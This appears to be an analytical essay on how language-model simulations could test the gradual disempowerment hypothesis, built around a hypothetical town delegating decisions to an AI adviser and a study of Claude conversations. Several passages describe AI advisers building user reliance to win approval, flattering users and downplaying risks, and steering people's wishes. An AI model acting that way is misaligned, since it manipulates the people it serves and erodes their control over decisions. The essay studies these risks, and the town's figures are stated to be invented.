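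The design is affordable for small simulations. Four models give 16 combinations, or 480 runs if each combination runs 30 times. If each run simulates a forum of 280 agents over 50 rounds, with one call per agent per round, the 480 runs would take about 6.7 million calls. They would cost about 340 dollars at the price in Larooij and Törnberg's earlier estimate, which was 5 dollars for 100,000 very short calls. Realistic prompts are much longer and would cost much more.

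Researchers could then look for the source of a same-model effect by having another model rewrite the adviser's messages without changing the argument. If the effect disappears, the users were probably responding to a familiar style. If it remains, shared beliefs are a more likely explanation.

Even if the same-model effect were close to zero, the simulated users might be unrealistic, because all the models might accept the same bad argument. The comparison would be more informative if it included two versions of one model as well as models from different companies. A larger effect between the two versions than between models from different companies would suggest that the mixed pairs are also partly affected.

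Finally, researchers need to compare the simulated users with people. They could add a row of human participants to the table and have them discuss a harmless choice with each adviser, such as which of two holidays to take. If people changed their minds half as often as the simulated users, the simulation would exaggerate the advisers' influence even without a same-model effect. Researchers can't ethically expose people to companions that encourage self-harm or accounts that spread election disinformation, so for those cases they would have to rely on safer comparisons and records of what has already happened.

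## What could simulations show about gradual disempowerment?

Nobody can test gradual disempowerment on a real society, because it would take decades and might be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis, ask researchers to measure how far it has gone and to "better characterize civilization-scale multi-agent dynamics". Simulated societies are an obvious candidate for this work. The argument is too broad to simulate in one piece, but it rests on four links that researchers could examine separately:

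1. Competition favours those who replace people with AI.
2. Institutions that no longer need people respond to them less.
3. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other.
4. The process is hard to reverse.

Like Schelling's board, a simulation could give a possibility proof by showing that certain conditions are enough to produce an outcome. Researchers could also use simulations to compare safeguards, find a threshold beyond which people's influence falls quickly, or forecast what will happen. The table shows which of these seem achievable.

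| Link | Possibility proof | Comparison of safeguards | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Yes | Yes | In the model, perhaps in one industry | Perhaps, for one industry over a few years |
| Less responsive institutions | Yes | Yes | Only in the model | No |
| Mutual reinforcement | Yes, but easy to build in by accident | Only roughly | Only in the model | No |
| Difficulty of reversal | Only of failure to recover within a set time | Yes | Only in the model | No |

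### What each link would need

Competition is the easiest to simulate. A company that checks every decision its AI systems make may be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Companies can also copy AI workers for the cost of computing power, and they pay no payroll tax on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI may soon take over, which makes replacement even more likely. A simulated market could show whether firms with human oversight lose customers, and whether firms keep following a rule that requires a human signature when breaking it is profitable. But the result would mean little if the designers assumed that AI does the work equally well for less money. In the simulated insurance market, an AI agent carried out real office tasks and made real mistakes, which avoided part of this problem.

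States depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all withhold their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state without this dependence to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its citizens. Researchers could simulate two towns that are identical except that one is funded by taxes on residents' wages and the other by a data centre, and see which council responds better to petitions. Either result would be open to doubt. The simulated officials might neglect residents because the language model was trained on text about rentier states, or serve them well because its developers trained it to be helpful.

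Reinforcement is harder to study because the outcome depends so heavily on how strongly the parts of society affect each other. Suppose AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them. They now depend on the state, while it no longer depends on their taxes, so an economic loss has become a political one. If each point of economic influence that people lose costs them *a* points of political influence, and each point of political influence costs them *b* points of economic influence, an initial economic loss of one point grows to:

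```
total economic loss = 1 + ab + (ab)² + ...  =  1 / (1 − ab)
```

With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, the total loss is 1.3 points. With both at 0.9 it is 5.3, and with both at 1 the loss continues until no influence is left. If losing their jobs made people more active in politics, *a* would be negative. With *a* at −0.5 and *b* at 0.5, the loss would shrink to 0.8 points. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a society in which AI does most of the work. Researchers can cut each connection in a simulation to see what it contributes, but its strength still comes from the designers or the language model.

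The final link is permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. A 20-year simulation can't show that, but researchers could let residents try to take decisions back after five, ten or fifteen years and measure how much influence they regain. A simulation that left out strikes, revolutions and help from abroad would make recovery look harder than it is.

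### The nearest existing simulations

Preliminary searches found no published simulation with language-model agents that tests the full hypothesis, though one may exist. The closest partial test is *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), in which four agents share a resource for twelve rounds. Across eleven language models, adding a dominant agent lowered the survival rate by 64.9 percent on average. This is evidence that unequal power can disrupt cooperation among AI agents. But the experimenters created the dominant agent, whereas the hypothesis is that AI systems gain influence because people hand over work and decisions to them.

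*Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a legal system, including judicial corruption, and reports crime rates close to real ones. Researchers could adapt the simulation to study what happens when AI replaces judges or officials, though that is not one of the paper's stated aims.

### A town that delegates its decisions

The following design is for a mixed simulation, and all its numbers are invented. A town has 1,000 residents and a council of seven officials. Each year the council makes 100 decisions about how to divide money between buses and car parks. The researchers set the share of these decisions that the officials hand to an AI adviser. Residents can vote, write letters, protest or move away.

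Asking residents whether they are content would be a poor way to measure their influence. If the adviser happens to favour buses, residents who like buses will be content even though nobody listened to them. A better method is to run the town twice. In the second run the researchers reverse the residents' preferences and leave everything else alone, then see how far policy moves:

```
             bus spending − bus spending with preferences reversed
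influence =  ---------------------------------------------------------
             spending residents want − what they want when reversed
```

Suppose residents want 70 percent of the money to go to buses in the first run, and 30 percent in the second, where their preferences are reversed. If the council spends 66 percent on buses in the first run and 34 percent in the second, its spending has moved 32 points in response to a 40-point change in what residents want, so influence is 0.8. If it spends 70 percent both times, influence is zero, even though residents in the first run got exactly what they wanted.

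Before running the whole town, the researchers test the adviser on its own. It reads an annual survey of residents and scores 0.6. If delegation had no other effect, influence would be 0.7 when half the decisions are handed over, halfway between the officials' score and the adviser's. The last column of the table shows this expected value.

| Decisions delegated | Bus spending | With preferences reversed | Influence | Expected influence |
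|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 34% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 65% | 35% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 63% | 37% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 57% | 43% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 95% | 52% | 48% | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The last two columns show that influence falls much faster than expected once the council delegates more than half its decisions. The researchers would have to look through the record for the cause. Perhaps residents stopped answering the survey after their letters went unanswered, which left the adviser with less information. Such a finding would be a possibility proof, and it would locate a threshold for this particular town.

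If bus spending varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, 30 runs in each direction would give each influence score a margin of error of about 0.13. The drop from 0.65 to 0.35 would be clear, but the one from 0.80 to 0.75 could easily be chance. The table would require 300 runs. Checking whether a model is too easily persuaded by itself would bring the total to 2,700, if three language models played the people and the adviser in every pairing.

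The measure would not detect an adviser that persuades residents to want whatever it recommends, because policy would still match their wishes closely. Researchers would therefore also need to compare residents' wishes with those of residents in a town without an adviser.

### How an assumption could produce the result

So far the researchers have set the share of delegated decisions. To learn whether a town drifts towards delegation, they would have to let the share change, and a designer might be tempted to write a rule for it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses this rule for a person's reliance on an adviser:

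```
next share = (1 − decay) · current share + growth · (1 − current share)
```

In the town, with growth at 0.2 and decay at 0.05, a council that starts by delegating 10 percent of its decisions delegates 27.5 percent a year later and eventually 80 percent. With the two values swapped, the share settles at 20 percent. The final share is always growth divided by the sum of growth and decay. Based on the table above, residents' influence would end up at about 0.3 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. The formula doesn't include anything the town's agents say, so even a convincing debate among officials about delegation would not change the outcome.

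Oberman states the rule explicitly, calls it a caricature, and proves what follows from it. In one example, an adviser rewarded for the user's approval has an incentive to build reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. Capping the adviser's influence limits how much control the user can lose. Erasing the memory of the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither safeguard undoes harm already done. Researchers could test the first in the simulated town by capping delegation at half of all decisions, and the second by giving the council a new adviser every year.

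Oberman also defines power more strictly, as what a person can secure no matter what the adviser says. A faithful adviser could keep residents' influence at 0.8 even if the officials no longer knew how to overrule it. Researchers could test for this by replacing the adviser with one that ignores residents and measuring influence again.

A fairer simulation would let the officials decide how much to delegate. But officials played by an agreeable language model would probably accept advice too readily, so the researchers would need data on how real people respond to it.

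### What real conversations could supply

The largest relevant data set comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values. In one common pattern, a user sends a romantic message exactly as Claude wrote it. Since transcripts rarely reveal what someone values, the study mostly rated the potential for harm. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for harm in the rest as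 none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret over a message.

The first column of figures comes from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The second converts the paper's percentages.

| | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
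| Delegated moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Delegated actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of actual harm can be more common than severe potential because the search for them also covered moderate cases. Mild potential was much more common than severe potential, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about society and culture, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

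These figures are approximate. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every case "mild" would fail only on the severe ones.

The rates are low, but researchers can't use them as the probability that an official follows bad advice. They come from private users' single conversations, while an official might consult the same adviser every day for years. There is also no comparison with advice from friends, which can be bad too.

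The most important number missing from the simulated town is how fast reliance grows. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, but this isn't a usable growth rate, because users choose which conversations to rate and the study can't show whether Claude, its users or their willingness to confide in it had changed. Following the same users for a year would be much more informative.

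Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so competition might reward a company for making its models worse if it trained them on these ratings alone. Users were much less positive when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, apparently because many already regretted it. But their ratings were still above average when the conversation had led them to a false belief.

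Kulveit and colleagues suggest institution-level measurements, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. These would be closer to the measurements needed for the town, but counting delegated decisions doesn't show whether people still influence them.

### Models that stop at a past date

Researchers could also test a simulation against historical events missing from its language model's training data. In an August 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the conversation study, discusses models trained only on text up to a date such as 1950. If such a model predicted later events well, researchers would have more reason to trust the same method with today's policy choices.

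The comparison with rentier states suggests a test. Libya found large oil reserves in 1959 and Norway in 1969. Libya became a dictatorship, while Norway remained a democracy. A model trained only on text from 1950 or earlier could play the officials and citizens of both countries, with and without the oil. To pass, the simulation would have to reach a different outcome for each country and show how much the oil affected it. It would fail if every oil-rich government stopped listening to its citizens.

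This test has practical problems. Much less text survives from before 1950 than today's models train on, so the model would probably be less capable. Later knowledge can enter the training data through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. The researchers also know what happened, which may influence how they describe each country. And there are few suitable cases, so correct predictions could be luck. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five countries would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right.

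Even a good result would mainly support the claim that governments neglect citizens they don't need. Machines have never replaced nearly all human work, so this method can't test the whole hypothesis.

### What equations show more clearly

Economists usually express such arguments as equations, which make it easier to see what a result depends on. In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, Stiefenhofer (2025) calculates the share of income that goes to AI labour and AI-owned capital. This share depends on the production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from its inputs.

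The simplified comparison below leaves out capital. L is the amount of human labour and A is the amount of AI labour. Each worker, human or AI, earns what one more worker of the same kind would add to production.

| Production function | What it assumes | Human share of income when A is 3 times L | When A is 99 times L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L + A | AI can replace people completely | 25% | 1% |
| √(L · A), a Cobb-Douglas function | AI can replace people only in part | 50% | 50% |
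| The smaller of L and A, a Leontief function | All work needs both | 100% | 100% |

The same growth in AI can therefore leave people with either almost none of the income or all of it. In the first row, their wages don't fall, but their share of a much larger economy shrinks to 1 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, because people may live well and still have little say in what the economy produces.

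Stiefenhofer writes that the Cobb-Douglas function illustrates a gradual shift of power to AI. But in his formula, the AI share depends only on fixed exponents, so adding AI doesn't change it. The shift happens only if the exponents change, and the function doesn't explain why they would.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models government with a different set of equations. It reports that people's capacity to govern falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. In this model, attention to visible crises takes resources away from long-term planning, institutions lose the expertise to challenge AI, and outdated values become fixed in the systems that run the state. Each process worsens the others. The model has no opposing process of comparable strength, so it isn't surprising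 that the safeguards only delay the outcome. The estimates also depend on how fast each process runs, which nobody has measured in a government that relies on AI to this extent.

Language-model agents could improve on such equations where the outcome depends on what people say to each other, for example when an official hesitates over a recommendation. *Too Human to Model* (2025) warns that lifelike agents make a simulation harder to validate and interpret, and recommends them for uses such as role play and studying how people and AI interact. A sensible compromise would be to use equations for the town's economy and language models for its council meetings. To test whether the conversations add anything, researchers could replace the meetings with a rule that officials accept, say, 70 percent of the advice, and check whether the results change.

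### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In real history, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, which may stop or reverse a trend. Jedlička adds that expectations can themselves change what happens, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of being replaced could therefore set off major conflicts before AI can replace most people.

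This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that those who hold back lose out to competitors and that AI could help states predict and suppress protests. They don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, which determines whether *a* is positive or negative in the formula for mutual reinforcement. Simulations could include parties, unions and protests, but language models that rarely refuse an invitation would probably resist too little, making the simulated town look easier to disempower than a real one.

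The rough notes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* question whether this is a separate danger. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and by default the owners are people. Wealth and power would become very concentrated, but some people would still have both. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask truthful AI systems whether they were losing control, and there would be few enough of them to coordinate a response. On this view, everyone loses influence only if the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people don't want, and a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better. The notes include a guess that universal disempowerment by well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

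In the interview, Duvenaud answers that ownership may not last. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. If people own an economy they neither run nor understand, their property rights could likewise stop counting for much. He concedes that this is one of the less clear parts of the argument. The historical comparison is also imperfect, because the wealth the aristocrats missed went to other people.

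The simulated town could help separate these possibilities if researchers reversed the preferences of one group at a time. If policy still followed the preferences of the adviser's owners but no longer followed those of other residents, power would have become concentrated. If it followed neither group's, everyone would have lost influence. Researchers could then substitute an adviser that reliably finds out what residents want and acts on it. If residents' influence recovered, the original adviser's misalignment was the problem. Their influence might even rise above the 0.8 they had when officials made every decision, which would support the notes' claim that handing decisions to well-aligned AI can be good for people.

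The notes also include an attempt at the most convincing version of the hypothesis. In it, about 20 companies compete to sell AI systems that don't seek power but aren't entirely truthful or loyal either. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on truthful systems use AI less and start fewer companies, so they gradually fall behind. Nobody plans this outcome, and many people deny that it is happening. The thumbs-up ratings slightly support this story, since users rated potentially harmful conversations above average. A simulated market with truthful and flattering products could show whether honest companies would survive, but only if the simulated customers chose between them as real customers would after months of use.
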